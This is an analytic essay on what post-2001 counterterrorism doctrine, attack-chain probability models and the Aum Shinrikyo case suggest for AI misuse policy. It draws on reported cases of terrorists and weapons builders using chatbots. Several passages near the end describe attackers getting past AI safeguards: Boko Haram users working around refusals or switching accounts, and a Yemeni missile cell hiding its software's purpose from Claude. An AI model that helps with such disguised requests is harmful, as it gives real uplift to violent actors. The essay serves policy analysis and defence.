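# What counterterrorism doctrine on asymmetric threats offers AI misuse policy

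## The doctrine built after 2001 and the attackers it was meant for

Counterterrorism doctrine is the body of general ideas by which governments decide how to prevent terrorist attacks: which stage of a plot to go after, what materials to guard, whom to threaten and whom to watch. Terrorism is much older than the doctrine, but the versions in use today mostly go back to the years just after September 11, 2001. The United States, Britain and the United Nations each drew one up between 2003 and 2006, and governments carried the same ideas over to biological weapons and to attacks on computer networks. People who make AI policy now draw on them too when they deal with AI misuse, which means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. (A system that causes harm on its own, with nobody intending it, is a different problem.)

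Counterterrorism doctrine seems relevant to AI misuse because in both cases someone with little money and no army might do enormous damage, and it is too dangerous for the defender to wait and see. It is harder to say whether the doctrine's ideas apply to AI misuse, because they were developed with a particular kind of attacker in mind.

### September 11 as the model case

Security writers call such an attacker an asymmetric threat, meaning one that has far fewer resources than the defender but can still cause great harm by striking where the defender is weak. The phrase became popular among American military planners in the 1990s. No country could then match the US armed forces in open battle, so the planners expected opponents to turn instead to terrorism, chemical and biological weapons, or attacks on information systems. Many of the opponents they worried about were states.

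In September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners, killed nearly 3,000 people and did damage worth tens of billions of dollars. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated in 2004 that the plot had cost between $400,000 and $500,000. Even at a deliberately low figure of $10 billion, the damage was at least 20,000 times what the plotters spent. The attack illustrated the idea of asymmetric threats more clearly than any war game had, and it was carried out by a private network with no state's army behind it.

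The White House's *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism* (2003) says that terrorists choose the moment of attack while "avoiding our strengths and exploiting our vulnerabilities". Analysts could no longer measure the enemy's strength by counting tanks, aircraft and ships. But the strategy also says that the asymmetry favors the United States. It claims that "the advantage belongs to us, not the terrorists", because a rich state with allies and good technology can put pressure on a small group everywhere at once. This claim depends on assumptions about what the small group needs.

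The White House wrote its strategy with al-Qaida in mind. It described an enterprise active in more than 60 countries, with training camps in Afghanistan, bank accounts, couriers, satellite phones and encrypted email, funded by front businesses, drug trafficking and credit card fraud. It sorted the supports of any terrorist organization into layers, each of which a defender can attack: grievances at the bottom, then an open international environment, then states that offer havens, then the organization itself, with the leadership on top. Terrorists, it wrote, "must have a physical base from which to operate".

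The White House wanted to shrink global terrorist networks into regional ones, and those into local ones, until terrorism was unorganized, localized, unsponsored and rare, and could be left to the police. The strategy could therefore succeed by its own measure and still leave lone attackers and small cells in place. Much of the worry about AI misuse now centers on these attackers, and the doctrine had the least to offer against them.

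### Four lists and what they share

The White House strategy had four goals: defeat, deny, diminish and defend. Defeating terrorist groups meant identifying, locating and destroying them. Denying them sponsorship, support and sanctuary was meant to "choke off the lifeblood of terrorist groups", meaning territory, funds, equipment, training, technology and free movement. The third goal was to diminish the conditions that terrorists exploit, such as failing states and unresolved conflicts. The fourth covered the defense of borders, infrastructure and citizens abroad, as well as the emergency response.

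Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, presented his own list in Madrid in March 2005, a year after bombs on commuter trains there killed 192 people. In *Secretary-General's keynote address to the Closing Plenary of the International Summit* (2005), he proposed to dissuade disaffected groups from choosing terrorism, deny them the means to attack, deter states from supporting them, develop states' capacity to prevent attacks, and defend human rights. He said that many of the measures states were adopting infringed those rights, and that this gave terrorists the moral high ground and helped them recruit. UN News (2006) reported that he based his formal recommendations to member states on the same "five Ds".

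Those recommendations led to a 2006 resolution, *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, in which the General Assembly adopted a plan with four parts: the conditions in which terrorism spreads, measures to prevent and combat it, help for states that lack capacity, and human rights. The second part contains the plainest statement of denial in any of these documents. Member states resolved to deny terrorists "the means to carry out their attacks", and also to keep them away from targets and reduce the impact of any attack. Keeping weapons out of terrorists' hands, protecting targets, and limiting what a successful attack achieves are three different tasks.

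Britain's strategy, CONTEST, dates from 2003. The government published the fourth version in July 2023, and the Home Office's *CONTEST 2023 Factsheet* (2023) keeps the original four headings. Prevent aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting them, Pursue to stop attacks, Protect to strengthen defenses, and Prepare to limit the impact of an attack that still occurs.

Laid side by side, the lists overlap a good deal.

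| Function | US strategy, 2003 | Five Ds, 2005 | UN strategy, 2006 | CONTEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people from turning to terrorism | Diminish | Dissuade | Part I | Prevent |
| Find attackers and stop them | Defeat | Develop (police, courts) | Part II | Pursue |
| Keep the means of attack from them | Deny | Deny | Part II | no heading of its own |
| Stop states from sponsoring them | Deny | Deter | Part II | no heading of its own |
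| Protect targets | Defend | no heading of its own | Part II | Protect |
| Limit the damage | Defend | Develop (public health) | Parts II and III | Prepare |
| Respect human rights | no heading of its own | Defend | Part IV | no heading of its own |

Denial of means, in the sense that matters for AI, is keeping the materials, tools or knowledge needed for an attack out of attackers' hands. Annan used the term to mean making it hard for terrorists to travel, raise money and get nuclear or radiological material, and did not include knowledge. The White House did promise to identify "sensitive information and technology" and keep terrorists from obtaining it, but gave this only one paragraph, compared with whole sections on havens and sponsors.

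The doctrine aims deterrence almost entirely at governments. The White House admitted that political pressure and sanctions had moderated some state sponsors but "had little effect on individual groups that can sustain an independent presence". Theorists distinguish deterrence by punishment (threatening costs after an attack), by denial (convincing attackers that they will probably fail) and by detection (making attackers think they are more likely to be noticed beforehand). Punishment also requires attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack.

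### Biology and computer networks

The plan from the start was to extend the doctrine to other weapons. In *Statement on the National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*, Bush (2003) presented the counterterrorism strategy as one of several, alongside separate strategies on weapons of mass destruction, cyberspace and critical infrastructure. However, the ideas did not carry over evenly.

Denial fits nuclear weapons best, since the material is rare and governments hold most of it. Annan gave up on it almost at once for biology. He put biological terrorism under the heading of developing state capacity because, he said, tens of thousands of laboratories would soon be able to make dangerous organisms. He said the best defense was local public health systems that could spot and cope with an outbreak, whether natural or deliberate. In the UN strategy of the following year, member states went a little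 further, asking for a shared database of biological incidents and taking note of a proposal for a common program with industry and scientists to keep biotechnology from terrorist use. Policymakers later looked to the trade in made-to-order DNA for a way to apply denial to biology too.

The 2003 strategy said even less about denial for computer networks. It mentioned intercepting terrorists' "cyber traffic", but nearly everything else it proposed was protection, which it called a shared responsibility of government and the companies that own and run the systems. This emphasis is unsurprising because an attack program is a file, and states have never been good at keeping files scarce. Defenders who cannot control the weapon spend instead on protecting the target and finding the attacker.

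### The doctrine in 2026

The UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy survives, but with weaker support. Member states had renewed it by consensus at every review since 2006, but on July 1, 2026 the United States called for a vote. The United Nations, in *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, recorded 140 in favor and three against (Argentina, Israel and the United States), with Japan abstaining by mistake. The text asks states to consider measures against terrorist use of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. It does not respond to recent AI developments, because negotiators deadlocked and rolled over the 2023 resolution, according to Saul's *A House Divided* (2026). When the Security Council met that September to mark 25 years since the 2001 attacks, its agenda included militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, according to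 Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

The American version changed more. President Trump signed a new counterterrorism strategy on May 6, 2026, the first since 2018. MP-IDSA's *The 2026 US Counterterrorism Strategy* lists the three types of terrorist group it names: drug cartels and transnational gangs, Islamist terrorists, and violent left-wing extremists. Sebastian Gorka, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism, told reporters the method is to identify threats and then neutralize them through law enforcement, military force or "strangling their financial resources", as CBS News' *U.S. to press allies to bolster counterterrorism efforts under new strategy* paraphrased him. The strategy also adds offensive cyber operations to the responses, according to Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026).

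The new US counterterrorism strategy omits much of the older doctrine. Holmer (2026), in *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, found no prevention policy in the document and no mention of human rights or the United Nations. She calls this "selective amnesia", since the United States had led and paid for much of that work. Jacobson, writing for the Washington Institute, a think tank, adds that the administration appears to no longer regard diplomacy and capacity building as key tools.

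Keeping the worst weapons from terrorists, by contrast, remains a priority. Seldon, in *White House Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy*, quotes the strategy as calling the denial of nuclear, biological, radiological and chemical weapons to terrorists a "no-fail mission", and The Jerusalem Post quotes its description of such weapons in private hands as "the most dangerous terrorist threat to America". The two functions in the table that AI policy borrows most, finding attackers and denying them the means to attack, therefore still have support on all sides, including from governments that agree on little else.

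### What a defender can control in AI

The AI models discussed here are programs, trained on huge amounts of text and code, that answer questions, write software and can work through long tasks by themselves. Each is stored as files of numbers called weights. Misuse policy depends heavily on who holds those files.

A hosted model's weights stay with the developer or another provider. Users reach the model only through the company's servers, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude, so the company can monitor what they do and cut them off. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and once the files are out, the developer can't control or recall them. Companies publish weights for good reasons, including research, lower cost and independence from a few large suppliers, and the great majority of people who download them mean no harm.

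Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban offenders. All of these can work together on a hosted model, but an open-weight model comes with only the trained refusals, and whoever downloads the model can change it. Developers look for gaps in safeguards by red-teaming, in which an authorized group acts as the attacker. A test is covert if the people or systems being tested do not know about it.

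Some companies that host models verify who a user is and whether the user's purpose is legitimate. Banks call this practice know-your-customer. The UN counterterrorism strategy urges states to apply the international standards on money laundering and terrorist financing, which require banks to check their customers. A company that hosts a model is in roughly the same position as a bank, because it sees the customer, keeps records and can refuse service. Once an open-weight model is running on a private machine, nobody can check the user, keep records or refuse service.

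How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success or speed over what they could achieve with other tools. A model that only repeats what an attacker could find in a library book or through a search engine therefore provides very little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

### Three assumptions

All four lists assume that attackers are few, dangerous means are scarce, and preparation leaves traces. There was mostly no reason to spell these assumptions out, but the case for applying the doctrine to AI depends on whether they hold there too.

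The White House came closest to stating that attackers are few when it described border security as a balance. Officials should let the "low risk, high volume" flow of people and goods pass and concentrate on "the criminal, hostile and fraudulent few". Small numbers let a rich defender spend heavily on each suspect. They also make attackers hard to identify. When the base rate (the share of a population that has the trait a detector looks for) is tiny, even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. Attackers could be few because few people want to commit mass murder, and because few of those who do are able to. The doctrine of 2003 did not have to distinguish these two reasons. AI could increase the number of willing people who are able, but it has no obvious effect on how many are willing.

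Denial depends on scarcity, which gives the defender a chokepoint, a step that most attackers must take and that a few suppliers control. Without a chokepoint, attackers who are blocked from one method substitute another method, target or supplier. The September 11 attacks do not fit the assumption of scarcity well, because the hijackers needed only small knives, flying lessons and airline tickets to turn the defender's own airliners into weapons. In 2005 Annan already saw the assumption weakening for biology. With AI, denial largely means restricting access to knowledge and skill, which a few companies can do while the best models are hosted but hardly anyone can do once comparable weights are public.

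Counterterrorism doctrine expects plotters to leave traces because an attack requires them to complete a sequence of steps, known as the attack chain. Recruiting, traveling, moving money and buying equipment all bring them into contact with other people, and the White House counted on this when it promised "to detect terrorist plans before they mature". The September 11 plotters left plenty of traces, which American agencies failed to put together in time. Plotters now leave fewer. The Home Office's *Counter terrorism strategy CONTEST 2023 Leaflet* (2023) describes a domestic threat from individuals that is "less predictable, harder to identify, investigate and disrupt". AI could make plotters either easier or harder to detect. Someone who might once have only visited a library creates a record on somebody else's server by asking a hosted model for help. But running an open-weight model at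 home creates no such record, and the plotter may no longer need the accomplice or expert whose phone call would once have given the plot away.

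## The attack chain: why most ambitious plots fail

In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army tried and failed to assassinate the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. It warned afterwards that "we only have to be lucky once", whereas she would have to be lucky always. The remark is still one of the best short descriptions of an asymmetric threat, since attackers can fail any number of times and try again, while the defender has to stop every attempt.

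Michael Levi reversed the IRA's remark when he presented his book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*. A group that wants to set off a nuclear bomb must acquire a weapon or the material for one, move it across borders and detonate it. Failure at any stage ends the plot, so the attackers must always be lucky, while the defender needs only one success. Levi and the IRA can both be right, because the IRA was talking about a series of plots and Levi about the steps within one.

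### Multiplying the steps

Let p₁ be the attacker's chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on. For a plot with n steps, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a plot has ten steps and the attacker has an even chance at each. The plot's chance of success, P, is then 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. Now suppose an AI model raises the attacker's chance to 0.8 at three of the steps and doesn't change the other seven. P rises to 0.4%. This is both a fourfold increase in risk and an increase of 0.3 percentage points, and people arguing about AI misuse tend to cite whichever figure supports their position.

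The choice matters less when there are many attackers. If N attackers try independently, each with probability P of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. Over 100 attempts, AI raises that chance from 9% to 33%.

| | Every step at 0.5 | AI raises three steps to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 9% | 33% |
| At least one success in 1,000 attempts | 62% | 98% |

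These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for any serious kind of attack. The table still shows why the same formula is reassuring about nuclear terrorism, since few groups will ever try to build a bomb, but much less so about computer crime, where one criminal can send a thousand malicious emails in a morning.

### One in a million or one in eighteen

In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) used this multiplication to argue that people worry far too much about nuclear terrorism. He listed twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a successful attack with a homemade bomb. For example, the group has to find poorly guarded uranium, corrupt insiders and keep them loyal, and recruit skilled technicians who keep quiet for months while they build a device they can't test. If the group has an even chance at each barrier, which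 Mueller considers absurdly generous, its chance of success is less than one in a million. If it has a one in three chance at each, that falls to one in about 3.5 billion. With an even chance at each barrier, a thousand separate attempts would together have less than a one in a thousand chance of producing a single explosion.

Mueller objects that writers on nuclear terrorism repeatedly call individual steps of a plot "not impossible". A plot that requires twenty such steps may be very nearly impossible. He contrasts the bomb plot with September 11, which took little skill and no help from criminals or strangers. The September 11 plot had few steps, yet the hijackers still failed with one of the four planes.

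Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, had already reached a very different number by much the same method in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He included four ways to get a weapon or the material for one: outsider theft, theft with an insider's help, purchase on the black market, and transfer from a state. He weighted each route's chance of success by how likely a group is to choose it, which gave a 20% chance of acquisition. He then assumed a 40% chance of turning what the group acquired into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it, which makes 5.6% per attempt, or about one in eighteen. With two capable groups, each having a 30% chance of trying each year, the risk is just over 3% a year and 29% over a decade.

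Bunn's figure for a single attempt is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's. Most of the gap comes from Bunn multiplying three numbers where Mueller multiplied twenty, rather than from any disagreement about terrorists or uranium. A group would need an 87% chance at each of Mueller's barriers to reach Bunn's 5.6%, and a 1% chance at each of Bunn's three stages to reach Mueller's one in a million. The number of steps in a plot depends partly on who lists them. Mueller notes that he could have split some of his entries into two or three, but splitting a step doesn't make the plot any harder, and an analyst who gives every new entry the same 50% halves the answer each time. This is probably the weakest part of his calculation, although his point about "not impossible" still holds.

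Bunn's inputs are guesses too. He knew of only three to six attempts to acquire nuclear material in the previous fifteen years, and he invites readers who disagree to put in their own numbers. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since he published, but that doesn't settle whether he was right, because a risk of 3.4% a year would still have left about an even chance of no bombing. Mueller quotes the physicist Richard Garwin as putting the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year in 2007. The record is stronger evidence against that estimate, since the chance of nineteen years without an explosion would have been less than 2%.

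Graham Allison is the best-known of those who expected an attack, and his forecast is harder to test. In 2004 he judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not "on the current path". In an article for NDU Press (2018), he stressed that he had also called such an attack preventable if governments took feasible, affordable steps. Mueller had complained years earlier that this kind of forecast can't be proved wrong, because the absence of an attack can always count as evidence that the path changed.

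Levi called the two camps "nuclear zealots" and "nuclear atheists" and placed himself in between. In an example from Levi that Mueller cites, a group facing ten barriers, with an 80% chance of passing each, has about a 10% chance of passing them all. If defenders could lower each chance to 70%, the total would fall below 3%, so Levi recommends many modest defenses over one perfect one. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of the book, highlights its comparison with drug smuggling. By American estimates, a shipment of cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35% to 70% chance of arriving. Smugglers can accept those odds because they send many shipments. A terrorist group with enough material for one bomb might not, especially since several analysts have found that such groups will risk their lives but dislike operations that are likely to fail.

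If that is right, the number of attempts also depends on P. In the worked example, AI raised the risk over 100 attempts from 9% to 33%. If the better odds also led twice as many attackers to try, the risk would reach 55%.

### Chains for computer intrusions and for AI

The phrase "kill chain" originally described how armed forces attack their enemies. American targeting doctrine has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and a failure at any of them interrupts the process. Analysts later drew similar chains for roadside bombs, running from the attackers' funding to the explosion. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to computer intrusions. In this version, intruders must study the target, prepare a malicious file, deliver it, trigger it, install lasting access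 and open a channel for remote control before they can steal or damage what they came for.

Hutchins and colleagues extended the basic idea to repeated attacks. They argue that intruders who fail usually come back, and that they reuse tools and infrastructure because rebuilding everything is expensive. Each failure therefore gives defenders information they can use to stop the next attempt. They describe three attempts by the same intruders over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery, examined what they had caught, and found that it exploited a previously unknown software flaw. In March the intruders reused the exploit but changed the packaging and delivery, which got them past the earlier defenses but not all of them. By June the defenders had protection at most stages. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

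This challenges the IRA's version of the odds and the formula for repeated attempts, which treats the hundredth try as no harder than the first. Mueller makes the same point about nuclear plots, since each foiled plot shows defenders a weakness to fix. But Hutchins and colleagues were writing about well-funded spies who kept returning to one rich company that had analysts to study every failure. An attacker who tries a thousand small businesses once each teaches any one of them very little. Defenders can learn from that attacker only if somebody sees many of the attempts together. A company that hosts an AI model may be able to do this for the part of an attack that runs through its servers.

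*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a "Misuse Chain" specific to AI. First someone acquires the capabilities to do harm, then the misuse causes harm, and finally society responds, for example by punishing the offender. Defenders can intervene at each stage. A developer could make an image model unable to produce sexual images of real people, a social media platform could stop such images from spreading, and a court could convict whoever made them.

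The Misuse Chain is more a map of places to intervene than a list of steps whose probabilities can be multiplied, as Mueller's can. Anderljung and Hazell assign no probabilities to its stages, and the attacker doesn't have to complete the last one. Its most useful feature is that it separates, within the first stage, AI capabilities from the other things an attacker needs. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell mention that researchers once used a drug discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins. A list of toxins harms nobody until someone makes and spreads one. Export controls on chemical weapons accordingly focus more on ingredients than on information.

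They also argue that interventions early in the chain tend to block more legitimate use, so developers and governments should prefer later ones when those are enough. They would restrict AI capabilities when the possible harm is severe, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be narrow.

The worked example gives some support for looking beyond the AI model. Taking AI away from the attacker lowers P from 0.4% back to 0.1%. A defender could achieve the same reduction without restricting the AI by cutting the attacker's chance at one of the other seven steps from 50% to about 12%. If that is feasible at some step, such as buying a rare material, it may well be cheaper. Otherwise, restricting the model looks better.

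### Where the formula misleads

The multiplication above gives the attacker one try at each step, but real plots rarely work that way. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis (2024) lists the steps leading to biological harm but warns that in practice they can "backtrack, repeat, or occur in a different order", as in ordinary research. If an attacker with a 50% chance at each step can try every step twice, the chance of passing each one rises to 75%, and P for ten steps rises from 0.1% to 5.6%, a much bigger change than the one from AI. With both second tries and AI, P is about 12%.

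Whether an attacker gets a second try depends mostly on whether anyone notices the first. Stealing uranium sets off a worldwide search, so the single-try formula is roughly right for that step, but a failed experiment in a private laboratory alerts nobody, and the experimenter can start again. Applying chain estimates from nuclear terrorism to biology therefore probably understates the chance that a plot succeeds.

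Averages can also mislead defenders, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 99 attackers in 100 have a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps, while one in 100 is good at everything and has a 90% chance at each. The skilled attacker succeeds about 35% of the time. The average success rate is only about 0.45%, but the skilled 1% account for more than three quarters of the successes. A defender who studied typical attackers would correctly conclude that they almost never succeed, but would miss most of the danger.

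In the same example, AI could add to the risk in two ways. It could help all the unskilled attackers with three steps, which would raise the average to about 0.75%. Or it could do nothing for most of them but make one more in every hundred good at everything, which would raise it to about 0.8%. A test that measures how much AI helps the average novice would easily pick up the first effect but could miss the second, even though they are about equally dangerous.

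The calculation goes wrong because the steps are correlated. The formula is exact if each p is the chance of completing that step for attackers who have completed all the earlier ones. But a group that has completed nine difficult steps is probably unusually capable, so its chance of completing the tenth is better than average. Success at one step can also lower the chance of success at another. Mueller observes that a group that recruits for absolute loyalty may have to settle for less competent technicians.

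Mueller took this objection seriously. He tried to choose barriers that were effectively independent, and he argued that even a thousandfold correction would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. But that correction may be far too small. If just one group in a hundred had a 90% chance of clearing each of his twenty barriers, the average chance of success across all groups would be about one in 800, roughly four million times his lower estimate. Mueller could reply that no such terrorist group exists, and he may be right, but his argument would then rest more on what is known about actual groups than on the multiplication.

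Attackers can also choose their route, and they have good reason to choose one the defender has neglected. Bunn argues that the most poorly secured sites dominate the risk of nuclear theft, because thieves are more likely both to pick them and to succeed there. Improving a few bad sites can therefore do more good than improving many decent ones. But closing one route helps less if attackers move to another. With Bunn's numbers, making insider theft impossible would cut the chance of a successful attack from 5.6% to 3.1% if the groups that prefer it gave up, but only to 4.8% if they all turned to the black market and its supply held up.

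### Aum Shinrikyo's two weapons programs

The best real test of these ideas is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. It ran the most extensive biological weapons program of any non-state group yet discovered. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the program from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of that research, set out its implications for bioterrorism in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

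Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult produced many tons of liquid meant to be deadly and sprayed it around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

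Bleek calls this failure "over determined". Aum probably never obtained a dangerous organism. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow it, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and its crude spraying methods would have harmed few outsiders. This is much like the chain Levi describes, except that no defender broke any of the links. The authorities didn't notice the first attacks. When neighbors later complained of a foul smell, police took samples but did not test them until 1995. In 1990 the arrest of three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase did make the cult dismantle its weapons facilities, because it feared a raid, but the police did not know what they had interrupted. The cult started again in 1992.

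Defenders learned nothing from Aum's failures with biological weapons, and the failures didn't deter the cult. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. The attack chain had stopped Aum's biological plots, but the cult had also been working on chemical weapons, which ultimately became its substitute. It killed and injured people with the nerve agent sarin on several occasions, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

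### Tacit knowledge

With the same people and money, Aum succeeded with chemicals and failed with biology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, attributed the difference largely to practical skill. At the report's launch, he said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A trained chemist, by contrast, can follow the recipe. The head of Aum's biological program had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria.

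Scholars call this tacit knowledge, skill that people learn only by practice and can't fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who both study biological weapons programs, have argued that analysts overrate materials and published instructions and underrate both this skill and the organization of the teams that have it. An article in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013) also treats tacit knowledge as a factor in the spread of nuclear weapons. Levi similarly dismisses the idea that terrorists can get the instructions for a bomb from the internet, saying that someone who owns a car manual still can't build a car in the garage.

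The optimistic reading for AI misuse is that Aum had more money, time and scientific training than almost any lone attacker will ever have, and still failed. If it failed for lack of practical skill, a model that produces text supplies written knowledge, which was already the easiest part to obtain. Batalis made a version of this argument in late 2024. She accepted that chatbots may appeal to non-experts, but pointed out that much of what they offer is also in scientific papers, laboratory guides and videos.

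A good reply to this is that Aum's people could read papers but seem to have lacked an experienced person to look at what they were doing and explain why it wasn't working. Current AI models are far better suited to that role than the chatbots of 2024. To extend Levi's comparison, someone who can phone a mechanic at every stage is much better off than someone with only the manual, though still worse off than a mechanic. Researchers have begun to measure the size of this advantage in trials. Such advice would matter most to attackers who can try repeatedly, because it helps them learn more from each failure.

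Aum was also careless. The cult tested its first product on mice, saw no effects, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. An adviser, whether human or AI, is little use to a group that ignores such results. Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to this kind of bungling as to the difficulty of biological weapons, and he thinks later groups may be less inept. A more patient group with Aum's money would be dangerous even without AI. With AI, it might not need to recruit an experienced microbiologist, which Aum never had, and so might avoid the risk of that recruit going to the police.

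## What AI has given attackers so far

Uplift is hard to measure in real cases because police and AI companies see what an attacker did with AI, but not what the same attacker would have done without it. Researchers can compare how people perform with and without AI in a controlled trial, but their volunteers are law-abiding people who may behave nothing like Aum Shinrikyo. Much of the disagreement about AI misuse comes from whether people put more trust in real cases or in trials.

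### Chatbots in terrorist plots

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots. Its researchers left out propaganda, which earlier work had covered well, and looked for cases where AI helped with an attack itself. They count at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. In one recent case, Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that he may have used AI to plan it.

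Eleven plots on two continents in nearly two years is a small number. The European Union alone recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). The attacks killed six people, and police arrested 486 suspects. The true number of plots involving AI is probably higher, since investigators learn that a suspect used a chatbot only if they read the suspect's phone or get the company's records, and they don't always publish what they find.

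The ICCT chose its cases because they involved AI, so the cases can't show whether plotters who use AI succeed more often than those who don't. To find out, investigators would have to check every suspect's devices for AI use and compare the outcomes.

A chatbot can also be involved in an attack without contributing much to it. DW reported that in May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after writing a manifesto with help from ChatGPT. The stabbing required no AI, though the chatbot may have helped him with publicity, which he cared about a great deal.

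The explosion at the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 was deadlier. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks how terrorists use the internet, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaida had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). Bomb-making research is more serious than a manifesto, but the finding doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers made any difference. Terrorists were building bombs long before chatbots existed, often from instructions they found online.

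### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence about an organized group comes from Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she describes interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. They told her they had started using AI years earlier.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports Juelich's findings from 57 interviews with 27 people. Interviewees said that both main factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. These units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders,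 and one session drew 30 to 50 people. When a model refused a request, trained users found a way around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts.

The former members said AI had helped them identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, make more powerful explosives and review attacks afterwards. One fighter recalled an attack where the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

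A competent officer could have given Boko Haram the same advice, but the group may not have had one. Aum Shinrikyo also seems to have lacked an experienced adviser. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter, who told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy". In the attack chain calculations, an attacker could repeat a failed attempt. A bomb-maker often can't, so advice that prevents one fatal mistake may be worth more than those calculations suggest.

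Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled attacks that were impossible before. The interviewees would have found it hard to separate AI's effect from that of the foreign trainers, who brought the laptops and may well have brought other military knowledge. The accounts also concern older models and safeguards. Still, Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026).

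Before this study, most experts believed that jihadist groups used AI largely for propaganda. They based that view on what such groups post online, which is mostly propaganda.

### Rocket engineers and virologists

AI companies have a different kind of evidence because they hold records of what users asked and what the model answered. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

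In one case, a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and another family of missiles. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the cell hid what the software was for.

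The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the engineers asked Claude to help work out why. Unlike Aum's members, who had ignored their failed tests, this group tried to learn from its own. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Before the ban, though, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could still use the toolkit afterward.

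Claude supplied only software labor for the missile, and the cell still had to find the hardware, build the rocket and launch it. The same is true of the other three weapons-building cases in the report, two in China and one in Russia, whose users already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. The Russian users were a small freelance team trying to build a swarm of drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision. AI seems to have saved these users months of programming, but no case shows someone without a weapons program acquiring one.

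The users in the report's five biology cases fit the usual picture of a terrorist even less. All were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Several were working on state-supported projects, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a model called Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

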